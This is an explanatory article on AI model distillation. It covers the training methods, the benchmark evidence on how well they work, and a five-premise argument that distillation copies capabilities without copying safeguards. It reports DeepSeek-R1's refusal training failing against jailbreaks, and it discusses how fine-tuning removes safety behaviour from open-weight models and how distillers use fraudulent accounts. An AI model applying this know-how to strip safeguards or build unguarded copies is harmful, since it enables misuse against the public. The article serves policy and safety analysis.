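# Model distillation: how cheaply it copies AI capabilities, and what happens to the safeguards

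## What distillation is and why it raises a safety question

Model distillation trains one artificial intelligence (AI) model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. The student is usually smaller or weaker. Developers mostly use distillation to make cheaper, faster versions of their own large models. It raises a safety question because anyone who can collect a model's answers can use them to train their own model. The teacher's developer may have worked hard to make the teacher refuse dangerous requests, but has no say in what the student will do.

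### How a language model is made

The safety question mostly concerns language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of connected simple calculating units. Each connection has a number, called a parameter or weight, that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. A training program sets these weights by giving the model examples, checking its output against them, and adjusting the weights a little each time the model gets something wrong.

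In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous amount of text. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper by the Chinese company DeepSeek, reports that the company pretrained its earlier DeepSeek-V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens from web pages and e-books. Pretraining produces a base model, which has learned a great deal of grammar, fact and reasoning but does not behave like an assistant. Given a question, it may well continue with five more questions, because many web pages contain lists of questions.

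Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes next. The developer gathers prompts with good answers and trains the model to imitate the answers. The model still learns by predicting the next word, but on different text. People or another model can write the answers.

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks and receives a reward when it succeeds. For a mathematics problem, the reward can depend on a simple check of the final answer. DeepSeek took the base version of DeepSeek-V3, skipped SFT, and trained it with such checks. Its score on the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. During this training, the model began to write longer and longer step-by-step working before each answer. This working is called a reasoning trace, and many companies hide it from users. Developers also use RL to teach caution. For R1, the finished model,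 DeepSeek collected 106,000 prompts with responses labelled "safe" or "unsafe", used them to train a second model to score safety, and included that score in R1's reward.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, estimates that developing a leading AI system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars.

### Teacher and student

Suppose someone asks a strong model why bread goes stale, and it answers, "Mostly because the starch slowly forms crystals after baking, which makes the crumb firm." A developer who wants a small model to answer like that saves the question and answer as one training example. The training program gives the small model the question and the words "Mostly because the", then checks the probability the model assigns to "starch" as the next word. If the probability is low, the program adjusts the model's weights to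 raise it slightly. It does the same for every other word of the answer, and then for tens or hundreds of thousands of other answers.

In this example, the strong model is the teacher and the small model is the student. The student can apply what it learned from the passage about bread to other questions. If a user later asks whether tortillas keep in the fridge, it will tend to answer as the teacher would, briefly and with the reason first. With enough examples on related subjects, it may also learn some of what the teacher knows.

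In this example the student saw one word at each step, the one the teacher actually wrote. But a teacher computes a probability for every possible next word. After "Mostly because the" it might put 70% on "starch", 15% on "water", 5% on "bread" and next to nothing on "violin". A developer with access to those figures can train the student to match the whole list. The figures are then soft targets, and they carry more information than a single word does, since they show which alternatives the teacher treats as near misses. A third variant, on-policy distillation, swaps the roles: the student writes the answer and the teacher scores it word by word. (The variants also differ in their loss functions, the formulas that measure a student's error.)

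"Distillation" now covers all of these. *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* (2026), from the newsletter Interconnects, points out that the technical term originally meant only matching a teacher's probabilities, which is impossible with models behind a commercial service because the service does not reveal the probabilities. In everyday use, the word now means training a weaker model on a stronger one's outputs, which is mostly supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on machine-written examples.

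### From model compression to DeepSeek-R1

The idea behind distillation is older than chatbots. In 2006, Cristian Bucila, Rich Caruana and Alexandru Niculescu-Mizil used an ensemble, a group of models that together predict better than any one of them alone, to label a large quantity of artificial data. Ensembles are slow and take a lot of computing power to run, so they trained one small model on the labels. They called this model compression.

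The term "distillation" comes from Hinton, Vinyals and Dean's 2015 paper, *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. They argued that the probabilities a model assigns to wrong answers are informative. An image classifier may give a picture of a BMW only a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, but a far smaller chance of being a carrot, and the ratio reveals something about how the classifier groups objects. In a test on handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a smaller one, trained in the ordinary way, made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large network's probabilities for each digit, it made 74. They then repeated the experiment with every 3 removed from the smaller network's training material. After one manual correction to its overall tendency to guess "3", it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test, evidently because the large network's probabilities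 for images of other digits had conveyed what a 3 looks like.

In these early cases the same people owned the teacher and the student. That changed in March 2023, when a group at Stanford University released Alpaca, a model trained on the outputs of an OpenAI model. The group collected 52,000 example answers from OpenAI's text-davinci-003 and used them to fine-tune LLaMA 7B, a small model from Meta, for less than $600 in total (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023, *Alpaca*). When five of the authors compared the two models in a blind test, Alpaca won 90 times and OpenAI's model 89. The group allowed only academic use of Alpaca, partly because OpenAI's terms of use forbade customers to build competing models from its outputs.

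Other imitations, such as Vicuna and Koala, followed within weeks, and some people in the industry concluded that companies with closed models would soon lose their advantage. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested this in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) by building a series of such imitations. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the imitations' outputs as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But the imitations had copied ChatGPT's confident, orderly style and very little of its knowledge, and broad imitation brought no improvement over the base model on tests of factual knowledge and coding.

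DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025 made distillation look much more powerful. The company also published six student models, which it made by fine-tuning Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama models on 800,000 samples generated with R1. It used no reinforcement learning on the students. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 28.9% on the 2024 AIME math exam, against 9.3% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. Its advantage didn't extend to graduate-level science questions, on which it scored 33.8% against GPT-4o's 49.9%.

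### An ordinary practice

Most distillation is unremarkable. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic calls it a widely used and legitimate training method and says that leading laboratories routinely distil their own models into cheaper versions for customers. In the same post, Anthropic accuses three Chinese laboratories of distilling its Claude models through fraudulent accounts.

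Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), an article on the company's site for sharing AI models, lists recent examples. Google trained Gemma 3 the classic way, with help from a larger teacher. But the teacher no longer has to be the larger model. For DeepSeek-V4, DeepSeek trained specialist models in different fields, then distilled them into one. Nvidia did the same for Nemotron 3 Ultra with more than ten specialists. In this setup, the teacher and student are usually the same size and start from the same base model, so the teacher's only advantage is extra training in one field.

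These cases differ from the ones that worry companies because the developer permits them. The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, counts distillation as authorised when it happens inside one company or under a licence that allows it. Adversarial distillation is done without the developer's permission, often through disguised accounts. The boundary is not always clear. DeepSeek reports that it did not deliberately include OpenAI outputs in the pretraining data for DeepSeek-V3, but that the web pages it collected contained many answers from OpenAI's models, so DeepSeek-V3 may have learned from them indirectly. Anyone who now pretrains on the open web is probably in a similar position.

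### Distillation, theft and direct retraining

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) defines an open-weight model as one whose parameters are publicly available for download. People often call such models "open source", but most releases leave out the training data and training software. A closed model stays on computers controlled by its developer or a licensed host, and customers send it text and receive text back. Gudibande and colleagues note that ChatGPT's customers cannot see its training data, next-word probabilities or design.

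Researchers can inspect the inner workings of an open-weight model, hospitals or ministries can run it without sending data elsewhere, and speakers of less common languages can adapt it for themselves. However, a company cannot take back an open model, Tse and colleagues observe, though it can still open a closed one later. The company also can no longer see what people do with the model after releasing it.

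Public debate often runs together three ways of getting hold of a capability that a developer wanted to keep under control.

Distillation trains a second model on a teacher model's outputs, without using the teacher's parameters. The second model resembles the teacher more in some respects than in others.

Stealing a model's parameters means copying the file that holds its weights, for instance by breaking into the developer's servers or bribing an employee. The thief doesn't need to train anything, and the stolen model is identical to the original, so it keeps every skill and every tendency to refuse that was trained into the weights.

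Direct retraining starts from an open-weight model, which anyone may download. Someone fine-tunes it on new examples, possibly to remove its safety behaviour, without needing a teacher model. Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safety training by accident. Tse and colleagues cite research in which this happened with harmless, widely used data.

Distillation and retraining an open-weight model can overlap. Most people who distil download an open-weight model and fine-tune it on the teacher's answers, as DeepSeek did with Qwen and Llama, so the same training run distils the teacher and retrains the downloaded model. The distinction still matters for policy. Better locks on a server room stop theft but not distillation. Limiting how many questions a customer may ask slows distillation, but has no effect on a model that people have already downloaded.

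### Refusal training and system safeguards

Developers protect models from misuse in two ways. Refusal training changes the model's parameters so that it declines harmful requests, using supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or both. System safeguards operate outside the parameters and consist of filters that screen questions and answers, staff or software that watch for patterns of abuse, and bans on offending accounts.

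DeepSeek's online service runs R1 behind what DeepSeek calls a risk control system. The system checks each conversation against a list of keywords and passes any match to a second model, which decides whether to withdraw the exchange. DeepSeek tested R1 with and without this system on 1,120 sensitive questions in Chinese and English, using GPT-4o to judge the answers. It then repeated the test with jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to make a model answer questions it would otherwise refuse.

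| Share of unsafe answers | Plain questions | With jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| R1 alone | 25.2% | 85.9% |
| R1 with risk control system | 8.5% | 4.3% |

R1's refusal training failed almost completely under attack, and the external system provided nearly all the protection, mostly by rejecting requests outright. People who download R1 get the model without that system. *DeepSeek-R1* recommends that anyone who offers the model as a service add a similar one, and acknowledges that further fine-tuning could undo the protections inside a public model. Criminals have no reason to follow that recommendation, though a company with a reputation to lose may well do so.

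### The argument in five premises

The Stanford group saw the difficulty in 2023. It put a content filter on Alpaca's public demonstration and a hidden statistical mark in its outputs, and conceded that people could get around both once they had the weights or had trained a similar model of their own. The Frontier Model Forum and Anthropic now make a broader case, that distillation can copy a model's most dangerous skills and leave its protections behind. Both have a commercial interest in the matter, since unauthorised students compete with the models that AI companies sell, but the argument can be set out without relying on either of them:

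1. Distilling a capability costs far less than developing it. The original developer paid for the research, the failed experiments and the long training runs. The distiller pays for a set of answers and a comparatively short run.
2. The student comes close enough to the teacher in the skills that matter. It does not have to match the teacher everywhere. For someone who plans to break into computer networks, a student that writes excellent code and terrible poetry will do.
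3. The teacher's safeguards do not come along. Filters and account bans remain with the teacher's developer. Refusals could in principle pass to the student, but a student that trains only on solved problems in mathematics or programming may never meet one.
4. Whoever holds the student can remove what safety behaviour remains. The holder has the student's parameters and can retrain them at will, with nobody watching.
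5. This gives bad actors something they could not easily get otherwise. The comparison is with the help already within their reach, from textbooks and search engines to existing open-weight models and jailbreaks of closed ones.

Safeguards on a released model therefore do not limit how far its capabilities can be misused. This applies even to closed models that customers use through a paid service, because a distiller needs only the model's answers. Even if a developer got its own model to refuse every dangerous request, the underlying skill could reappear in a student model that refuses nothing.

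The argument depends on all five premises. If distillation cost as much as original development, only organisations that could already build such a model could afford it. A student would be of little use to an attacker if it fell well short of its teacher at the dangerous task, or if it kept its refusals and resisted retraining. And if attackers could already download an equally capable unguarded model, distilling another would not help them.

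## Is distillation more effective than ordinary fine-tuning?

The claim that distillation is more effective than ordinary fine-tuning can mean several things, because the most common kind of distillation, training on a teacher model's written answers, is itself supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The training program runs the same way whether a person or a model wrote the answers.

What the teacher adds matters for the safety argument. If a strong model's answers taught a student no more than human-written answers do, a distiller would gain little by collecting them, and developers could worry less about where their models' outputs end up. The evidence bears on four comparisons:

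- soft targets against single correct words, with the same training data;
- SFT on teacher-written answers against SFT on human-written ones;
- on-policy distillation, in which the student writes and the teacher scores, against SFT on a fixed set of teacher answers;
- distillation against reinforcement learning (RL) on the same small model.

### How soft targets work

A language model first gives every possible next word a score, then turns the scores into probabilities with a formula called softmax:

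p(i) = exp(z(i) / T) / sum over all words j of exp(z(j) / T)

Here z(i) is the score of word i, and T is the temperature, a number the developer chooses. At T = 1 the formula gives the model's ordinary probabilities. A higher temperature flattens them, so unlikely words get a larger share.

Suppose the teacher could choose among only three words after "Mostly because the" in the sentence about stale bread, and gave them scores of 4, 2 and 0.

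| Next word | Teacher's score | Target in ordinary SFT | Soft target, T = 1 | Soft target, T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| starch | 4 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| water | 2 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| bread | 0 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.09 |

In ordinary SFT, "starch" is right and the other two words are equally wrong. With soft targets, the student also learns that "water" is a much better guess than "bread". At a temperature of 1, the probabilities of both words are small, but a temperature of 2 raises them enough that the difference between them makes up a good part of the target.

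The usual loss function for distillation combines both kinds of target:

L = (1 − a) × CE(y, q) + a × T² × KL(p_T, q_T)

- L is the loss, the number that training tries to make as small as possible.
- y is the correct word, and q stands for the student's probabilities at temperature 1.
- CE is the cross-entropy, which here is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the student gives to y.
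- p_T and q_T are the teacher's and the student's probabilities at temperature T.
- KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence: for each word, multiply p_T by the logarithm of p_T / q_T, then add up the results. It is zero when the two lists match and grows as they move apart.
- a is a weight between 0 and 1. At 0 the formula reduces to ordinary SFT, and at 1 the student learns from the teacher's probabilities alone.

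The factor T² is a correction. Hinton and colleagues showed that raising the temperature shrinks the adjustments that come from the soft targets by roughly T², so multiplying by T² lets a developer try different temperatures without upsetting the balance between the two terms. (They wrote the second term as a cross-entropy too. It differs from the divergence only by an amount that depends on the teacher, so training comes out the same.)

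Suppose one student gives the three words the same scores as the teacher, while another swaps the scores for "water" and "bread", giving 4, 0 and 2. Both put 87% on "starch", so ordinary SFT gives them the same cross-entropy loss, 0.14. With a = 0.5 and T = 2, the full loss is 0.07 for the first student and 0.38 for the second. Training on the full loss will therefore keep correcting the second student, even though its first choice is already right.

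Raising the temperature helps because good teachers are often nearly certain of their answers. In handwriting recognition, Hinton and colleagues point out, a network might give one handwritten 2 a one-in-a-million chance of being a 3 and a one-in-a-billion chance of being a 7, and do the reverse for another 2. Those ratios show which 2s look like 3s and which look like 7s, but at a temperature of 1 the numbers are too small to influence the student. The temperature can be too high for a very small student, however. With 30 units in each layer, temperatures between 2.5 and 4 gave the best results, probably because such a small student can't absorb all of the teacher's finer distinctions.

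### Soft targets against single correct words

Hinton and colleagues compared the two methods on speech recognition. They used a network with about 85 million parameters to identify which part of a speech sound each short slice of audio contained. After training on 2,000 hours of English, it classified 58.9% of test slices correctly. With 3% of that data and one correct label per slice, the same network reached 44.5%, and the researchers had to stop training early to avoid a sharp drop in accuracy. With soft targets for the same 3%, it reached 57.0% without early stopping.

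The comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of soft targets. The teacher had trained on all 2,000 hours, so its probabilities carried information from the 97% that the student did not train on. Distillation is meant to pass on such information, but it gave the student more to learn from, so the student was not simply making better use of the same material. In another test, which used the full data for both methods, the ordinary network scored 58.9%, and an identical one that also learned from the averaged probabilities of ten networks scored 60.8%.

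Google DeepMind ran a similar comparison on language models for *Gemma 2* (2024). The team pretrained a 2-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens, once to predict the word that actually came next in the text and once to match a 7-billion-parameter teacher's probabilities for the next word. The average score on three benchmarks was 60.3 without the teacher and 67.7 with it. In three smaller models, with 200 million, 400 million and 1 billion parameters, the teacher lowered perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next word, by two points (from 23 to 21 for the smallest and from 17 to 15 for the largest). This was pretraining, not fine-tuning, but it isolates the effect of the targets well because the student's size and the amount of text stayed the same in each comparison. It doesn't account for the compute needed to run the teacher.

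### Learning from whole answers

Researchers use the term "sequence-level distillation" for SFT on a teacher's written answers. This method produced Alpaca and DeepSeek's student models, and it works without access to the teacher's probabilities.

Ordinary SFT on text the teacher wrote is closely related mathematically to training on soft targets, as *Extremely Sparse Supervision Incentivizes Reasoning Ability* (2026) explains. At a temperature of 1, the divergence between teacher and student has two parts. One depends only on the teacher, so training can ignore it. The other is the student's average loss over all the words the teacher might write next, weighted by how likely the teacher is to write them. Instead of computing that average over the whole vocabulary, one can sample a single word from the teacher and compute the student's loss on it, which is the loss used in ordinary SFT. Over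 enough samples, the two methods have the same target.

In the bread example, the teacher would write "starch" about 87 times in 100 and "water" about 12 times. A student that sees the probabilities learns this from one example. A student that sees only text would need dozens of answers to the same question, and in practice it usually gets one or a few. So a distiller who can see only text needs more of it, but enough text can still convey anything that the teacher's ordinary probabilities contain.

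*TokAlign* (2025) compared the two methods on small Pythia models, with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 model as the teacher and 235 million tokens of training data. Learning from the teacher's probabilities beat learning from its text by up to 4.4%. To use the probabilities, the researchers first had to give the student the teacher's vocabulary, because two models that split text into different tokens don't produce comparable lists of probabilities. Training on the teacher's text avoids this problem because any student can process text with its own vocabulary.

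### Teacher-written against human-written answers

Much of a teacher model's value seems to come from its ability to write out its reasoning at length, which people seldom do. In *Distilling Step-by-Step!*, Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2023) asked PaLM, Google's 540-billion-parameter model, to explain its answers to questions from four datasets. If a question asked how much more carpet a room needs, for instance, PaLM would multiply the room's length by its width and subtract the area already carpeted. The researchers then trained small, 220-million-parameter T5 models to produce both the answers and the explanations.

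On e-SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, a student trained with explanations on 87.5% fewer examples did better than one given ordinary fine-tuning on all the human-labelled answers. The reduction was smaller on other datasets: 75% on a harder one of the same kind, 25% on common-sense questions and 20% on arithmetic problems.

The students trained on explanations also had the human labels, so the experiment does not show that the teacher's answers are better than human ones. In a second set of tests, PaLM supplied the labels as well, and explanations again helped on all four datasets. The experiment therefore shows that students learn more from a teacher's answers and explanations together than from its answers alone.

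Developers' practices also provide indirect evidence. Google fine-tuned Gemma 2 mostly on answers from a larger model. *DeepSeek-R1* argues that human-written reasoning alone cannot bring out a model's full capabilities, because it would rarely include long chains of trial and self-correction. But a company may prefer machine-written answers simply because they are cheap and plentiful.

Distillation still benefits from human judgement. Hinton and colleagues got significantly better students by training them on the correct labels, at a low weight, as well as the soft targets. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), when Alibaba prepared reasoning examples for its Qwen3 models, it discarded teacher answers with wrong results, signs of guesswork or heavy repetition, and had people check the problems that the teacher kept failing. The ChatGPT imitations of 2023 showed that a broad mix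 of chat answers may teach a student little except style.

### When a stronger teacher makes a worse student

*Stronger Models are Not Always Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) found that larger and stronger models were not reliably better teachers. It compared twenty models as teachers by fine-tuning five base models on their answers to instructions. The usual measures of answer quality predicted the results poorly because they did not account for how well an answer suited the particular student model.

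*The Quality-Utility Paradox* (2026) offers an explanation based on small models and mathematics. When a stronger model improves the reasoning in a training example, it also tends to rewrite it in a style far from the student's own, and the change in style can hurt the student more than the better reasoning helps. When the stronger model's style already suits the student, better answers do make better students. This may reconcile studies that had seemed to disagree about strong teachers. Such studies also differ in whether they give the teachers equal computing budgets or equal numbers of examples. In one study that the paper discusses, weak teachers, which need less computing per example, produced better students on an equal budget because they could write more examples, while strong teachers sometimes did better when the number of examples was equal.

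A mismatch of this kind mainly slows a distiller down, because there are many possible teachers and the distiller can test several on a small scale before paying for a large set of answers.

### Why students drift from fixed answers

SFT on a teacher's answers has another weakness, even when the teacher suits the student well. During training, the student predicts each word of an answer from earlier words that the teacher wrote, but in use it has to continue from its own. Sooner or later it makes a mistake that the teacher would not have made, which leaves it continuing from a kind of text that was not in its training data. This makes another mistake more likely, and the answer drifts further from what the teacher would have written. Researchers call this exposure bias.

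Long answers are affected most. A student that averages one slip per thousand words has about a 63% chance of making at least one in a thousand-word answer, and reasoning traces can run to many thousands of words. *On-Policy Distillation*, a post by the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab, compares this way of learning to watching a grandmaster play chess. The moves are excellent, but they come from positions a beginner will rarely reach.

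SFT can also damage what a model already does well. When Thinking Machines Lab fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on its own answers, which should have changed nothing, the model became worse at following instructions. The lab thinks this probably happened because each batch of answers differs a little from the model's average behaviour, so training shifts the model slightly and the answers no longer match what it would write.

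### On-policy distillation

On-policy distillation deals with drift by letting the student write the training text:

1. The student writes an answer to a prompt.
2. The teacher reads the answer and computes, for each word, how likely it would have been to write that word at that point. It does not write anything itself, so this step is quick.
3. The training program compares the teacher's probability for each word with the student's.
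4. The program adjusts the student to make words that the teacher finds unlikely less probable.

If the student gives a word a probability of 50% and the teacher gives it 5%, the penalty is the natural logarithm of 0.5 / 0.05, or about 2.3. If both give it 50%, the penalty is zero.

Averaged over the student's answers, these penalties form a "reverse" KL divergence. The soft-target loss weights each word by the teacher's probability, so it penalizes a student for giving low probability to anything the teacher might write. The reverse version weights words by the student's probability and penalizes the student for writing what the teacher would not. A small student that can't learn all of the teacher's approaches to a problem will then tend to settle on one that the teacher is likely to use, instead of learning several badly.

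Thinking Machines Lab gives an example in which a small Qwen model, the student, was asked how many ice cubes would be left in a hot frying pan. The student treated the question as pure arithmetic and didn't account for melting. The teacher gave the heaviest penalties to the words that began the wrong lines of reasoning. It gave almost no penalty to the final answer, which was wrong but followed naturally from what the student had already written. Ordinary RL would have indicated only that the whole answer had failed.

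Alibaba compared the methods on Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. It first trained the model on fixed teacher answers, then continued training in two separate ways, starting from the resulting model each time and both using only mathematics and programming prompts. A GPU hour is one hour of computing on one of the specialised processors used for AI.

| Training of Qwen3-8B | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench (programming) | GPU hours |
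|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed teacher answers | 55.0% | 42.8% | 42.0% | not reported |
| The same, then RL | 67.6% | 55.5% | 52.9% | 17,920 |
| The same, then on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 65.5% | 60.3% | 1,800 |

On-policy distillation clearly beat RL here, using a tenth of the computing time. The comparison with training on fixed answers is less direct, because the model that scored 74.4% started as the model that scored 55.0% and then received more training. A fair test would use the extra 1,800 hours to train the starting model on more of the teacher's answers.

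Thinking Machines Lab estimated how much less computation on-policy distillation needs than fine-tuning on fixed teacher answers. It first fine-tuned the base version of Qwen3-8B on teacher answers to 400,000 prompts, which brought the model to 60% on AIME 2024. On-policy distillation then raised the score to 70% with about 77,000 prompts. From the rate of improvement during fine-tuning, the lab projected that fixed answers alone would need about 2 million prompts to reach 70%. By that estimate, on-policy distillation used about 9 times less computation, or 30 times less if the computation used to generate the fixed answers is included. No one trained the model on 2 million prompts to check the projection, and the lab offers a training service that runs on-policy distillation.

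Training on fixed answers can also raise scores well above 70%. According to the company's post, DeepSeek trained a Qwen3 model of the same size on answers from a later version of R1, and it scored 86% on the same exam. Text from a very strong teacher may therefore be more effective than word-by-word scores from a weaker one. Thinking Machines Lab also got slightly better results with an 8-billion-parameter teacher than with the 32-billion-parameter one it had planned to use, which again suggests that a teacher's fit with the student can matter more than its size.

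On-policy distillation also depends on a good starting point. It can make a student's better habits more frequent, but it has difficulty teaching words and ideas that the student would never produce. Alibaba and Thinking Machines Lab therefore both ran SFT on teacher answers first. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that the method fails when teacher and student reason in very different ways, and that starting with SFT can fix this. The method also fails when the teacher is just a larger model with the same training, because it has little new to teach.

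Other researchers have found on-policy distillation unstable. In *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026), the standard method improved the student on a logic puzzle at first, but performance then collapsed and the student never caught up with its teacher. With a modified version, the student avoided the collapse and overtook the teacher. *On Policy Distillation* (2026), a blog post about a paper on the method's failures, calls the word-by-word score surprisingly brittle on long tasks. In *Step-Level On-Policy Distillation*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) agree that on-policy distillation often beats training on fixed answers with much less data, but they think its guidance is too fragmented. They have the teacher respond to the student's work in longer steps, which puts their method between on-policy distillation and SFT.

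### Several teachers at once

Like DeepSeek-V4's developers, the developers of other recent models have distilled several specialists into one. *MOPD-Router* (2026) lists MiMo-V2-Flash, GLM-5, Kimi K3 and Nemotron-Cascade 2. The method is a form of on-policy distillation in which the specialist in the relevant field scores each of the student's answers.

*MOPD* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2026) provides perhaps the cleanest comparison of on-policy distillation with training on fixed teacher answers, because every method started from the same model and both kinds of distillation used the same teachers. The researchers, most of them at the Chinese company Xiaomi, worked with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and used RL to train specialists in mathematics, instruction following and software engineering. The overall score below is 0 for the starting model and 1 for a student that equals the specialist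 in each field.

| Method | AIME 2025 | IFBench (instructions) | SWE-bench Verified (software) | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 45.4% | 42.7% | 35.8% | 0 |
| Specialist teachers | 54.8% | 78.4% | 51.2% | 1 |
| SFT on the specialists' answers | 51.6% | 81.0% | 45.8% | 0.82 |
| RL on all three fields together | 52.7% | 75.0% | 48.8% | 0.88 |
| On-policy distillation | 51.5% | 77.9% | 50.4% | 0.94 |

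On-policy distillation did best overall, but SFT did better on IFBench, where it even passed the specialist, and joint RL did better on AIME 2025. The advantage over SFT was largest in software engineering, where a model works through many steps and has many chances to go wrong. This is what one would expect if drift is the main problem with fixed answers. On-policy distillation also needed far fewer examples than joint RL. In the two fields outside mathematics, it used about 25,000 to 30,000, while joint RL used 150,000 or more. However, that count leaves out the RL used to produce the specialists, a step joint RL does not require.

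The method also worked at the larger scale of MiMo-V2-Flash, which has 309 billion parameters. The model scored 94.1% on AIME 2025, against 93.9% for its specialist teacher, but scored 2.2 points lower than the specialist on IFBench. According to the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), developers can also use Xiaomi's formula to add an ordinary RL reward to the teachers' scores, combining the two approaches in one training run.

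Combining teachers often works less well. *Janus-MOPD* (2026) reports that the student usually fails to learn all the skills at once because the fields differ too much. In *No Pain, More Gain* (2026), a student nearly matched its teacher in finance but had trouble learning the skills of the medicine and tool-use specialists, which had been trained with SFT. It did much better when the researchers first blended the specialists' parameters into it.

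The teacher doesn't have to be a specialist. According to Hugging Face, GLM-5's developers used an earlier version of the model as a teacher to restore skills that had faded during later training. Cursor trained its programming model, Composer 2.5, using a copy of the same model as the teacher, and gave that copy a hint about how to behave. The student learned to behave that way without the hint.

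### Distillation against reinforcement learning

RL needs no teacher, so for someone with enough computing power it is the natural alternative to distillation.

DeepSeek compared reinforcement learning with distillation on Qwen2.5-32B, a base model with 32 billion parameters. It trained one copy with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and science problems, and the other with supervised fine-tuning on R1's answers.

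| Model from Qwen2.5-32B | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | Graduate-level science (GPQA) | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL only | 47.0% | 91.6% | 55.0% | 40.2% |
| SFT on R1's answers | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 57.2% |

The distilled model scored higher on every test, by a wide margin on the harder ones. DeepSeek concluded that RL on small models takes enormous computing power and may still fall short of distillation.

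Mistral, a French company, got a different result. For *Magistral* (2025), it trained a 24-billion-parameter model in three ways: by SFT on reasoning from its larger model Magistral Medium, by RL alone, and by SFT followed by RL. The three versions scored 65.4%, 65.8% and 70.7%, respectively, on AIME 2024. RL alone scored 5.4 points higher than SFT alone on graduate-level science and 2.2 higher on MATH-500, but 5.8 lower on LiveCodeBench. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) compares average scores across each company's tests. Distillation averaged 71.55 and RL 58.45 at DeepSeek, while the averages at Mistral were much closer, at 60.71 and 58.91.

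The teachers may explain much of the difference. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME 2024, almost 33 points more than DeepSeek's small model after RL. Magistral Medium scored 73.6%, only about 8 points more than Mistral's small model after RL, so the small model had less to gain from distillation. The companies also used different starting models and RL methods, and RL is hard to do well. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that RL improved base models' reasoning more than distillation did, both at 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and at 32 billion.

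Once a strong teacher exists, distillation is usually faster. Thinking Machines Lab trained a model with RL, then used on-policy distillation to train the original base model to match it. The student matched its teacher in fewer than 10 training steps, compared with 70 for RL, and used 50 to 100 times less computation. RL gives the model roughly one piece of information per answer, whether it was right or wrong, while on-policy distillation gives it one for every word.

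Some evidence suggests that distillation also widens the range of problems a student can solve. When Alibaba gave Qwen3-8B 64 attempts at each AIME 2024 problem, the share it solved at least once was 90.0% before further training, 90.0% after RL and 93.3% after on-policy distillation. RL had made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve, but had not increased the share it could solve. These results come from one model, and the 3.3-point gain is a single extra problem on a 30-problem exam, although the 2025 exam gave the same pattern.

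Distillation can't replace RL at the frontier, where nobody has a better model to learn from. DeepSeek says that going beyond its own result may still require stronger base models and larger-scale RL. For someone who wants to catch up, distillation and RL also work well together, and Mistral reached 70.7% by combining them.

### What a text-only service allows

Distillation is usually more effective than the alternatives, but how much more depends on the comparison. The best-supported gains come from methods that customers of a closed model can't use, because the methods need probabilities that the service hides. Training on soft targets requires these probabilities, and so does on-policy distillation, which uses the teacher's probability for each word of the student's text.

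| Comparison | How far "usually more effective" holds | Possible with text alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Soft targets against single correct words | Well supported, from small networks to language models | No |
| Teacher-written against human-written answers | Likely for reasoning, if the teacher suits the student; direct tests are lacking here | Yes |
| On-policy distillation against fixed teacher answers | Mostly holds, especially on long tasks and after a first round of SFT | No |
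| Distillation against RL | Holds when the teacher is far ahead of what the student could reach alone; otherwise disputed | Yes, as SFT on the teacher's answers |

A distiller with access only to text can learn from the teacher only through SFT on its written answers, but this is still a powerful method. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student scored 72.6% on AIME 2024 this way, and the later 8-billion-parameter one scored 86%. The distiller can then continue with RL on problems that have checkable answers, as Mistral did, without using the teacher again. But DeepSeek owned its teacher and could train its students on R1's full reasoning. Customers of a closed service that hides its reasoning traces may have only the final answers. Anyone who distils an open-weight model also has the traces and the probabilities, and can use every method in the table.

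## What distillation costs compared with training from scratch

The first premise of the safety argument is that distilling a capability costs far less than developing it. Published estimates of the saving range from a few-fold to several thousand-fold, mostly because they leave out different costs. A full account of what it takes to produce a student would include:

- the teacher's outputs, which the distiller buys from a service or generates by running an open-weight model;
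- the student's training on those outputs;
- the base model the student starts from, which somebody had to pretrain;
- the teacher's own training;
- the research behind both models, including salaries and failed experiments.

A distiller normally pays only for the teacher's outputs and the student's training. The Stanford group spent under $600 on Alpaca, which covered OpenAI's answers and a short fine-tuning run. Meta had already paid to pretrain LLaMA, the model they fine-tuned, and OpenAI had paid to develop the teacher. Researchers also built s1, a reasoning model from early 2025, from models that other companies had paid to develop. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on only 1,000 examples from a Google model. *Llamba* (2025) describes students of Llama 3 that needed less than 0.1% of the training data of comparable models, but Meta had trained their teacher on trillions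 of tokens.

### Where a 2,000-fold saving comes from

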